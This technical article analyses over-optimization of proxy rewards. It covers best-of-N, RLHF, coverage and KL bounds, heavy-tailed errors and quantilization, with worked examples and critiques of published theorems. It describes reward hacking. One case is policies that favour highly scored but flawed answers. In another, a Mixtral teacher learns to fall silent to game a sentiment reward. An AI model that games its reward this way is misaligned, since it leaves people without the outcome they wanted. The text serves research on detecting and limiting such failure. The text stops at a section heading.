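# When to stop optimizing an objective you only partly trust

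## The problem: a proxy that is accurate only where it has been checked

In machine learning, a proxy objective is a score that a program optimizes in place of what its designer wants. The builders of a chatbot want helpful answers, but they cannot pay people to read all the millions of answers produced in training, so they fit a second model to a sample of human judgments and optimize that model's scores. Such a proxy is usually accurate on cases like those in the sample and less accurate elsewhere. Optimizing the proxy helps at first, but it can start to do harm once the search reaches cases unlike any in the sample. The harm doesn't show in the proxy score, which keeps rising. This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control.

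How far to push such a score is a practical question with several competing answers, and comparing them takes some vocabulary.

### Terms

The *true objective* is what the designer wants. Nobody can evaluate it freely while the optimization runs; otherwise the program would optimize it directly. The *proxy* is the learned or hand-written score that stands in for it. The *reference distribution* is the distribution of options on which the designer has reason to believe the proxy, such as logged data or the answers a language model gave before optimization. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such a distribution "trusted" only in the sense that the proxy's average error under it is small, which still allows an enormous error on a rare option.

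*Optimization pressure* is how much the proxy is optimized, measured in training steps, number of samples or distance from the reference distribution. *Over-optimization* means further gains on the proxy that lower the true objective. A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing among options, and its *regret* is how much less true value it achieves than a named better policy. The comparison policy varies between papers, so their regret figures are often not comparable. A *stopping rule* is any rule that limits optimization of the proxy, such as a time to halt, a cap on the number of samples or a penalty for straying from the reference distribution.

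### Three settings

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy on the rewards that follow its actions. In offline RL, the program never acts during training and learns only from a fixed log of past actions and results. This suits cases where interaction with the environment is undesirable or impractical, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026). The program uses the log to learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, and then looks for the policy with the highest estimated value. The true objective can't be measured until deployment. In the classical version of the problem, according to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the resulting policy is final and isn't corrected through later experience. The value estimates can be wrong even before the search for a policy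 begins, because fitting the value function involves maximizing over all possible next actions, including ones that never occur in the log. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) attributes gross overestimates to that step.

Bayesian optimization is used for objectives that are expensive to measure, such as the yield of a chemical reaction at different temperatures and concentrations. After each experiment, the program refits a surrogate, a statistical model that is quick to compute and gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every untried setting. The program uses both in a formula called the acquisition function to pick the next experiment. Between experiments, the program is therefore optimizing a proxy. But it can still pay to measure the true objective, and each new measurement corrects the surrogate at a setting that looked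 promising. Much of the stopping problem here is deciding whether another measurement is worth its cost.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model to people's preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a reward model fitted to these comparisons gives every answer a score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) formally states the task as maximizing the expected proxy reward, which is the reward model's score, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the original model, which is the average log ratio between new and old probabilities. Another method, *best-of-N*, draws N answers from the language model without further training and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Developers can in principle send new answers to annotators at any time, but this is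 slow and expensive, and the reward model usually stays frozen within a single run. The distribution of the language model's answers changes as it trains, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats distribution shift as a central concern of RLHF.

### Random and systematic error

An annotator in a hurry sometimes clicks the wrong answer. This kind of random error differs from one judgment to the next and averages out over enough judgments. Systematic error is the same every time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that learned in training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. More scores from that model would show the same preference, so averaging them would not remove the error.

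A formula in Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, shows what averaging can and cannot do. If k judges make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Adding judges to a panel averages out their independent errors but not the bias they share. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while their independent noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's verdicts therefore look much steadier but are hardly less biased. Language models used as judges are likely to share much of their bias if they were trained on the same data.

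Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) separate two causes of error in a model's estimates. One is misspecification. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship, for example, stays wrong even with infinite data. The other is regularization, which pulls a flexible model's estimates toward a default so that it does not fit noise. The resulting bias can be small on the historical data but large on the cases that a new policy brings up, and it fades only in regions where more data accumulate.

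Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in cities, calibrating the simulation to a real program but arranging the outcomes so that no placement policy could beat random assignment. A standard method, which fits a model of employment and then uses the same kind of model to judge the optimized placements, still reported gains of around 60 percent. Their theoretical examples are if anything more worrying, because they include all the usual safeguards: the model is accurate on held-out data, treatment in the historical data is random, and the policy is chosen and evaluated on separate samples.

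Some systematic errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if the proxy equals the true objective plus a constant, every score is wrong but the ranking is still correct, so choosing by the proxy does no harm. The danger depends on whether the error is larger on the options that optimization favors.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

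Even when estimates have no systematic error, the option with the highest estimate tends to be overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and an analyst's estimates of them are unbiased, independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options, it averages 1.54. The estimate the analyst acts on is too high on average because choosing the highest estimate favors options whose value was overestimated.

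The general proof takes two steps, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let i be the option with the highest estimate V and j the option with the highest true value μ. Then

V_i − μ_i ≥ V_i − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j.

The left inequality holds because μ_j is the largest true value, and the right one holds because V_i is the largest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, V_j − μ_j is zero on average, so the overestimate V_i − μ_i is zero or more on average.

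The expected overestimate is smaller when the options differ a lot in true value. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, it is 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time. The 2006 article printed 0.22 for this case because of a faulty simulation. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaces that figure.

Overestimating an option's value does not by itself make choosing it a bad decision. A statistics blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), emphasizes this, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the related point that someone who minimizes regret cares only about true outcomes. Choosing the best option gives zero regret, however inflated its estimate. In the example with three worthless options, the analyst is disappointed by 0.85 on average but loses nothing, because no better option was available.

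Best-of-N behaves the same way when the errors are random. Suppose true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the scores have standard deviation s, and a share λ of their variance reflects true quality. If m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (0.85 for N = 3, 1.54 for N = 10), the winning score exceeds the mean by s × m on average. Arbuzov's formula puts the overestimate at (1 − λ) × s × m, which leaves a real gain of λ × s × m. Both grow with N. A Bayesian correction can remove the overestimate, but even without one, drawing more samples never lowers the expected true quality.

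So normally distributed noise cannot produce over-optimization. Some other kind of error must occur among the highest scores. Demski and Garrabrant call the harmless case regressional Goodhart and contrast it with extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches a region where the proxy and the goal no longer correlate. They add that this breakdown may not be visible under weak optimization.

### The three-answer example

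A small example has both the early benefit and the later harm. A language model gives three kinds of answers to a prompt, with these frequencies and scores:

| Answer | Frequency | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Flawed | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |

The flawed answer might be a confident fabrication that the reward model rates above everything else. The reward model is still an excellent proxy on the reference distribution, where it is exactly right for 99 answers in 100 and has an average error of 0.01. A designer who checks it against 100 random answers has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of seeing no flawed ones. The error is systematic by construction, so rescoring the flawed answer returns 1.0 every time.

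Best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever the N draws include one. The chance that they include none is 0.99^N. The chance that all N are ordinary is 0.90^N. A good answer wins in the remaining cases, with probability 0.99^N − 0.90^N. Flawed answers contribute nothing, so the expected true value is

0.8 × (0.99^N − 0.90^N) + 0.5 × 0.90^N = 0.8 × 0.99^N − 0.3 × 0.90^N.

| N | Chance of a flawed answer | Mean proxy score | Mean true value |
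|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.532 | 0.522 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.633 | 0.584 |
| 14 | 0.131 | 0.758 | 0.626 |
| 42 | 0.344 | 0.865 | 0.521 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.927 | 0.293 |

Going from N to N + 1 draws changes the true value by 0.03 × 0.90^N − 0.008 × 0.99^N. The positive term, the gain from replacing ordinary answers with good ones, starts out larger but shrinks by 10 percent with each draw because all-ordinary batches become rarer. The negative term, the loss to flawed answers, shrinks by only 1 percent. The two terms cross between N = 13 and N = 14, so the true value peaks at N = 14. From N = 42 on, best-of-N does worse than taking the first answer. Best-of-100 has a regret of about 0.33 compared with best-of-14, even though the mean proxy score rises with every draw.

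A designer who knew the whole table would stop at 14 or ban the flawed answer. Real designers have only the proxy column and a rough idea of the frequencies.

### What experiments have found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurement of such a curve in language models. Using human judges would have been too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold standard", as the true objective, which they could query as often as they liked. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, preferring the answer it scored higher in each pair. The team set aside a tenth of these labels for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, by best-of-N or RL.

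Under both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and let R be the gold score, set to zero at the start. The curves that fitted were

- for best-of-N, R = d(α − βd);
- for RL, R = d(α − β log d).

Here α governs the early gain and β the later erosion, and their values differ by method and proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for RL. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying out candidates, not by deriving them from theory, and they concede that the RL form cannot hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it at N up to 60,000.

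Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the damage grew more slowly. A larger language model gained less from optimization, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect, so d is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. In RL, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings.

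Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution, much as in the three-answer example. For instance, longer answers may be better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length. If the only error were noise independent of quality, the gold score could rise forever under the previous argument's assumptions. Their experiment doesn't measure the gap between the labels and what people really want, because the gold model is itself a proxy for what people want.

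Later experiments have reproduced the rise and fall outside the original set-up. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on rubric rewards, where a language model checks each answer against a written list of criteria. They had a stronger model grade the same answers on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score went on to reach 72 percent. On a science benchmark, the drop from the peak was 21.5 points. The stronger judge is also imperfect, but a constant bias would shift its whole curve and could not cause the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-N form, fitted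 about equally well, so the evidence is much stronger for a rise and fall than for the logarithm.

Findings on the amount of data have changed more. In the 2022 results, the effect of the number of comparisons followed no clean law. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold score grew slowly, roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so squaring M multiplies the gain by only about 1.41. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, because log M fits almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest proxy) and slightly better for that proxy when the labels are noisy.

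*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the curve under best-of-N and similar methods: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. It also states a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose that in the three-answer example, one answer in 10,000, taken from the flawed share, is excellent, with a true value of 1 and the highest proxy score. The curve then peaks at N = 15, falls to about 0.05 near N = 440, and has risen past its earlier peak by N = 10,000. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if true value, as a function of proxy score, has only one turning point. The original example meets this condition, and anyone who stops at the first decline is assuming that their own case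 does too.

Averaging can also hide harm in a gold score. *CriticHack* (2026) describes runs on simulated robot tasks in which the overall success rate rises while one kind of failure becomes more common. A test that checks only for a drop in the average would pass those runs.

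## How error grows as the policy leaves the reference distribution

In the three-answer example, the reward model's average error on the reference distribution is only 0.01, yet best-of-100 returns a flawed answer 63 percent of the time. Most guarantees for stopping rules depend on one inequality, which limits how fast the error can grow as a policy moves away from the reference distribution.

### The change-of-measure inequality

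Write π₀(y) for the probability of an answer y under the reference distribution and π(y) for its probability under the optimized policy. Let e(y) be the proxy's error, meaning the proxy score minus the true value, and let ε² be the average of e² under the reference distribution. The average size of the error under the policy is

Σ π(y) |e(y)| = Σ π₀(y) × [π(y)/π₀(y)] × |e(y)|.

The right-hand side is an average, under the reference distribution, of a probability ratio times an error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two averaged squares. Hence

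average error under π ≤ √(C × ε²).

Here C is the policy's *coverage*, the average under the reference distribution of the squared ratio π/π₀. Despite the name, higher coverage is worse. It is 1 when the policy matches the reference distribution, rises as the policy concentrates on answers that are rare under that distribution, and is infinite if the policy gives any answer that has zero probability under it.

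In the three-answer example, ε² is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. A policy that always gives the flawed answer has a ratio of 100 on that answer and 0 elsewhere, so its coverage is 0.01 × 100² = 100. The bound is √(100 × 0.01) = 1.0, which equals the actual error because the ratio is proportional to the error, the condition for equality in Cauchy-Schwarz. The bound is loose under mild optimization and nearly exact once the flawed answer dominates. For best-of-14, coverage is 6.3 and the bound is 0.25, about twice the actual error of 0.13. For best-of-100, coverage is 41.7 and the bound is 0.65, just above the actual error of 0.63.

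The same step bounds regret. Suppose π scores at least as high on the proxy as some comparison policy π*. Any regret must then come from the difference in their errors, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives

regret ≤ ε√D, where D = Σ (π*(y) − π(y))² / π₀(y).

Expanding the square shows that D is at most the sum of the two policies' coverages. A designer who maximizes the proxy over all policies with coverage at most C therefore has regret of at most √(2Cε²) against any of them. Because of the square root, halving this bound requires cutting either C or the mean squared error to a quarter of its value.

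### No algorithm can do much better

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a matching lower bound. They consider any algorithm that can sample from the reference distribution and query the proxy but never sees a true value. Take any C from 16 up to the largest coverage a policy can have. Then there is a proxy with mean squared error of at most ε², a true objective, and a comparison policy with coverage of at most C, such that the algorithm's regret is at least

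¼ √(Cε²).

In the proof, the proxy is zero for every answer, so it contains no information. The algorithm settles on some policy π. An adversary then picks a comparison policy π* and makes an answer's true value proportional to (π* − π)/π₀, scaled so that the mean squared error is exactly ε². The regret comes out at exactly ε√D, so the upper bound is attained. The adversary only has to make D large:

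- If π has coverage above C/8, the adversary compares it with the reference distribution. D is then the coverage of π minus one, which is at least C/16.
- If π has coverage of C/8 or less, the adversary compares it with a mixture of the reference distribution and the policy of highest coverage, tuned so that the mixture's coverage lies between C/2 and C. D is then at least C/8.

These are the two ways to get a stopping rule wrong. In one case the policy has gone too far and should have stayed put, and in the other it has stopped short of something better. An algorithm that sees only the proxy can't exclude both. (The construction ignores any limits on the range of true values. With finitely many answers, a small enough ε and a constant added to both scores take care of that.)

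With ε² = 0.01 and C = 16, the best possible guarantee lies between 0.10 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not very reassuring even for a proxy that is right 99 times in 100. The lower bound concerns the worst case, and a stopping rule may do far better on a particular problem. But a substantially better guarantee requires something beyond ε², such as an assumption about where the errors lie or new measurements of the true objective. Measuring ε² is also hard. A designer who checks 100 answers and happens to see no flawed ones would estimate it at zero.

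### Three ways to measure distance

Coverage, C, is one of three common measures of how far a policy has moved. The largest probability ratio π(y)/π₀(y) over all answers is a stricter measure. For best-of-N, this ratio never exceeds N, because an answer can be selected only if it appears among the N draws. KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio, is the loosest. KL is at most log C, and C is at most the largest ratio. Chi-squared divergence is C − 1, or half that in the convention of Huang and colleagues, so it carries the same information as coverage.

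The differences show up when a flaw is rare. A policy that samples from only a quarter of the reference distribution has a largest ratio of 4, a coverage of 4 and a KL divergence of log 4, or 1.39, so these are comparable budgets. The table gives the highest probability a policy can put on a single flaw within each budget.

| Reference probability of the flaw | Largest ratio ≤ 4 | Coverage ≤ 4 | KL ≤ 1.39 |
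|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.017 | 0.21 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 0.0017 | 0.13 |

Making the flaw 10,000 times rarer cuts the first column by a factor of 10,000 and the second by about 100. The KL column falls by a factor of only 3.5, because KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio.

The average error can therefore be large even when the KL is small. If the mean squared error is 0.01 in every row, the error on the flaw grows as the flaw gets rarer, from 1 to 10 to 100. Under the coverage budget, the average error stays below 0.2, as the inequality requires. Under the KL budget, it can reach 0.45, 2.1 and 12.8 in the three rows, and it can grow without limit as the flaw gets rarer still. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, no single error can exceed 1, so the average error can't exceed the probabilities in the table.

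Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that KL is the mean of the log ratio, while rare answers depend on the tail of its distribution. They prove that the share of a policy's answers with a ratio of N or more is at most KL/log(N/e). In the last row of the table, the policy puts a probability of 0.128 on an answer that has become 128,000 times likelier. The bound is 0.129, so no bound based on KL alone could be much tighter.

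KL also grows with the length of the answer, because it adds up over the answer's tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the training data and the fitted model grew in proportion to sequence length, while the tail share didn't depend on it. The same KL budget can therefore be stricter for a long answer than for a short one. Chen and colleagues also point out that neither KL nor the tail share can be estimated in general when the probabilities behind the data are unknown, as with logged human behavior. Estimation is easier when the reference is a language model, because its probabilities are available.

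Each distance reflects a different assumption about how bad the worst error can be. A cap on the largest ratio is the strictest, but it isn't always the best choice because it also excludes some good policies. Huang and colleagues note that policies formed by exponential reweighting can have modest coverage but an exponentially large ratio on a few answers. They also cite an earlier result that a KL penalty can fail to achieve regret of order √(Cε²) however its strength is set, which is one reason some newer algorithms penalize chi-squared divergence instead.

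### Heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxy scores with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the proxy scores of reference answers have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive KL budget, some policy within the budget has an average proxy score above M.

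The construction takes a high threshold t and raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. This raises the average score by at least about c. The KL divergence is about (c/t) × log((c/t)/P(t)), where P(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. This is less than (c/t) × log(1/P(t)). With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases. For example, if P(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, a threshold of 10,000 raises the average score by 15 with a KL divergence of about 0.02. Increasing the threshold to a million gives the same rise in score with a KL divergence of about 0.0003.

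That gain in the proxy may bring no gain in true value. If the true value has a light tail, its average returns to the reference level as the KL divergence approaches zero. So when errors make the proxy heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, some policies can have arbitrarily high proxy scores but be no better than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that all the benefit is lost, not that the policy does worse than the original. This part of their argument doesn't assume that error and true value are independent. It also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished answer, so a policy can reweight answers by their scores alone.

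The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A bounded score rules them out. Real language models have finitely many answers up to any given length, so their scores can only approximate a heavy tail. Clipping the scores is an easy way to impose a bound, but it can distort the objective. For example, a stock-trading program trained on clipped profits could receive the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

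A KL penalty works when tails are light and errors are independent of true value. The policy that maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each reference probability by exp(score/β), up to normalization. If the score is true value plus an independent error, this multiplier is the product of a factor for true value and a factor for error, and the error factor doesn't affect the distribution of true values. Lowering β then shifts the policy toward answers with higher true value, and if true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light tails, but it holds only when the tails are thinner than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution are. With an exponential tail, the objective has no maximum once β is small enough.

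Even when all tails are light, optimizing a proxy can fail if its error is not independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of V. If we keep only the answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then as the threshold rises, almost all the remaining answers are mediocre ones with large positive errors. The paper gives the limit of their average true value as 0, but it should be 1, because answers near the top of the noisy range need a smaller error to pass the threshold. With either limit, true value stops improving while the proxy score keeps rising.

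Heavy-tailed error is also a problem when selecting by threshold, so it isn't specific to KL. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the samples that pass returns to the reference distribution's average.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL (nats are the units of KL with natural logarithms) and raise average reward by less than 0.03. They found no sign of a heavy tail in this search, though it couldn't cover every possible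 sequence.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues say the likely explanation is that errors in real reward models are not independent of true value. The errors in the three-answer example, whose scores never exceed 1, also depend on true value.

### When the reference is itself a model

So far we have assumed that the designer trusts the reference distribution. In RLHF, this distribution usually comes from a language model trained to imitate human text, and the designer trusts the humans more than the model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether keeping a policy close to the model also keeps it close to the people the model imitates.

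A policy can stay close to a reference that imitates humans and still be far from the humans themselves. Suppose the humans never take a certain action and the imitator takes it once in a thousand times. The KL divergence of the humans from the imitator is only 0.001. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the humans, because it sometimes does what they never do. Measuring coverage instead of KL divergence doesn't help, because the error is in the reference.

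An imitator has to assign some probability to behavior the humans would never choose, because its data doesn't settle what they would do in an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of human behavior and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Any such model can be modified to behave identically until some unprecedented event E and then switch to a policy that nearly maximizes the reward. The modified program is longer by only the Δ bits needed to describe E, the reward function and the target level of reward, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can distinguish them. After E, a policy can therefore switch to near-maximal reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about Δ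 bits, however long it keeps acting.

More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a safe KL budget hardly increases with data. The result concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, so how far it applies to real language models is an empirical question.

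Researchers tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model, which played both a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher when the student's replies had positive sentiment, within a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. These exchanges used few tokens, so more replies could be rewarded. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, as the argument predicts, because once the conversation had settled into silence, the imitator assigned high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher settled into silence only part of the time.

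If a policy stays within 10 nats of its reference and nearly always behaves in some way, the reference must behave that way in at least about one in 22,000 conversations (e^10). Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers fall silent that often. If they don't, the policy was further from the humans than from the imitator. A separate language model judged the unoptimized teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 89 percent of comparisons. When the team lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, empty replies became no rarer at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the KL per token had fallen. They advise developers to track total KL. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is a simple behavior for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

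One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the humans it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of a human action, so any policy that stays within a given KL divergence of the imitator also stays within that divergence of the humans. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Sometimes no policy meets the KL limit. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute this imitator for a language model.

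### Full optimization and the value of a little pressure

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify for full optimization to be safe. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy that scores outcomes. A highly capable agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. They compare the policy's true value with two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best average value of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and does little harm. The second, V̄, is the average value from fully optimizing a reward function that contains no information about either, which a capable robot might do by rearranging the world at random. They assume that V̄ is close to zero and well below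 V₀, and they call an outcome catastrophic if the average value falls below a threshold V† between the two.

Their main theorem is a lower bound on information. Let p be the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome if it tries, averaged over possible environments. Let σ be the standard deviation of true value under the V̄ baseline. To reach V†, the proxy must contain at least

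(1/p) × kl(V†, V̄ + σ/2)

bits of information about the true objective, where kl(a, b) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in most of the roughly 1/p situations that might arise, and each costs separate information.

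If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ/2 is 0.01, and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. A human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit, and Aouad and colleagues trained their proxies on at most 300,000 comparisons. However, a reward model built on a language model also draws on information about human preferences in the language model's training text. Nobody has measured p or V̄ for a real system. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues imagine that describing one safe outcome takes terabytes and that a designer would need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes, but these figures are illustrations.

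The bound requires that true rewards be independent of which outcomes are attainable, and also independent and identically distributed across outcomes. The second condition is very strong, because under it learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about the next, and a reward model could never generalize. If a million bits could completely describe the designer's wishes, a million bits would be enough for any p. The theorem applies only where no such short description exists, and that assumption is close to its conclusion.

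Marklund and colleagues relax the condition by grouping outcomes into cells. Rewards are equal within a cell and independent between cells, and p becomes the probability of reaching a cell. They argue that this changes little if the outcomes in a cell are all attainable together or not at all. But suppose a cell holds 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with probability 0.001. The probability that at least one is attainable is then 0.63, and the factor 1/p drops from 1,000 to 1.6. So the size of the bound depends heavily on how correlated the attainability of similar outcomes is, and Marklund and colleagues assume the degree of correlation.

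Their other theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimization pressure. It assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes. The agent starts from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies and maximizes λ times the expected proxy score, minus the KL divergence from that starting point, so a larger λ means more pressure. If, with positive probability, some of these starting policies are truly better than others, then for every K > 0, some proxy with at most K bits of information about the true objective and some pressure λ > 0 give an average true value above V₀.

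The theorem shows only that the proxy and the pressure λ exist. In the proof, the proxy is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent normal noise, and the true value has a positive slope at λ = 0. The theorem does not show how to find λ or how large the gain is, and it guarantees nothing about a proxy that the designer already has.

By the same calculation, the slope at zero for a given proxy is the covariance between proxy score and true value under the starting distribution, averaged over environments. In the three-answer example, starting from the reference distribution, the covariance is 0.0049, so a little pressure raises the true value. If flawed answers made up 4 percent of the reference distribution instead of 1 percent, with correspondingly fewer ordinary answers, the covariance would be −0.0022, and even the slightest pressure of this kind would lower the true value.

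## Quantilization: choosing at random from the top fraction

If a policy does harm by making rare options much more likely, a simple remedy is to cap how much more likely any option can become. Jessica Taylor proposed a rule of this kind, *quantilization*, in a 2016 workshop paper written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The rule has one parameter, a fraction q between 0 and 1:

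1. Rank the options by proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, keep options until their total probability under the reference distribution reaches q. If the last option would overshoot, keep only part of its probability.
3. Choose at random among the kept options, in proportion to the probabilities kept.

With q = 1, quantilization is just sampling from the reference distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes ordinary maximization over the options with nonzero reference probability. MIRI's *New paper*, the 2015 announcement of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them, which would make the resulting program a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

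### The cost bound

Suppose the proxy leaves out some cost c(y) that is zero or more for every option y. The designer doesn't know which options are costly. Write Q(y) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing y and π₀(y) for the reference probability. Step 3 divides each kept probability by q, so Q(y) is at most π₀(y)/q. Therefore

Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ [π₀(y)/q] c(y) = (1/q) × (average cost under the reference distribution).

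A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. Demski and Garrabrant use this bound to choose q. If the average error on the reference distribution is 0.01 and the designer will accept an average overestimate of 0.1, q should be 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

This cost bound can be tighter or looser than the one based on coverage. A quantilizer's coverage is at most 1/q, so by Cauchy-Schwarz its average error is at most √(ε²/q), where ε² is the mean squared error. In the three-answer example with q = 0.1, the coverage bound is 0.32, while the cost bound is 0.1, which is the actual error. The cost bound is tighter when the error is concentrated on a few rare options. If every option had an error of 0.01 instead, the cost bound would still be 0.1, but the coverage bound would be 0.03.

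The proof needs the cost to be non-negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens without that condition. Let the hidden reward be the true value minus the proxy score, and suppose its average under the reference distribution is at least −k. If no option's hidden reward exceeds some cap b ≥ 0, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

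(its expected proxy score) − k/q − b(1 − q)/q.

The last term accounts for possible hidden benefits and equals 9b when q = 0.1. Hidden benefits matter because they can offset hidden harms, so that the reference policy's hidden reward averages zero. A quantilizer may then keep the harms and drop the benefits.

With no cap on hidden benefits or harms, every policy except the reference distribution can do arbitrarily badly. An adversary can put a huge harm on an option that the policy chooses more often than the reference does, and a balancing benefit on one that it chooses less often. If the harms are capped but the benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either copying the reference distribution or maximizing the proxy, depending on the numbers. Carey's theorem for this case, as printed, bounds every policy by both guarantees, but the proof supports only the weaker, more sensible claim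 that no policy can beat the better of the two.

### What the rule is optimal for

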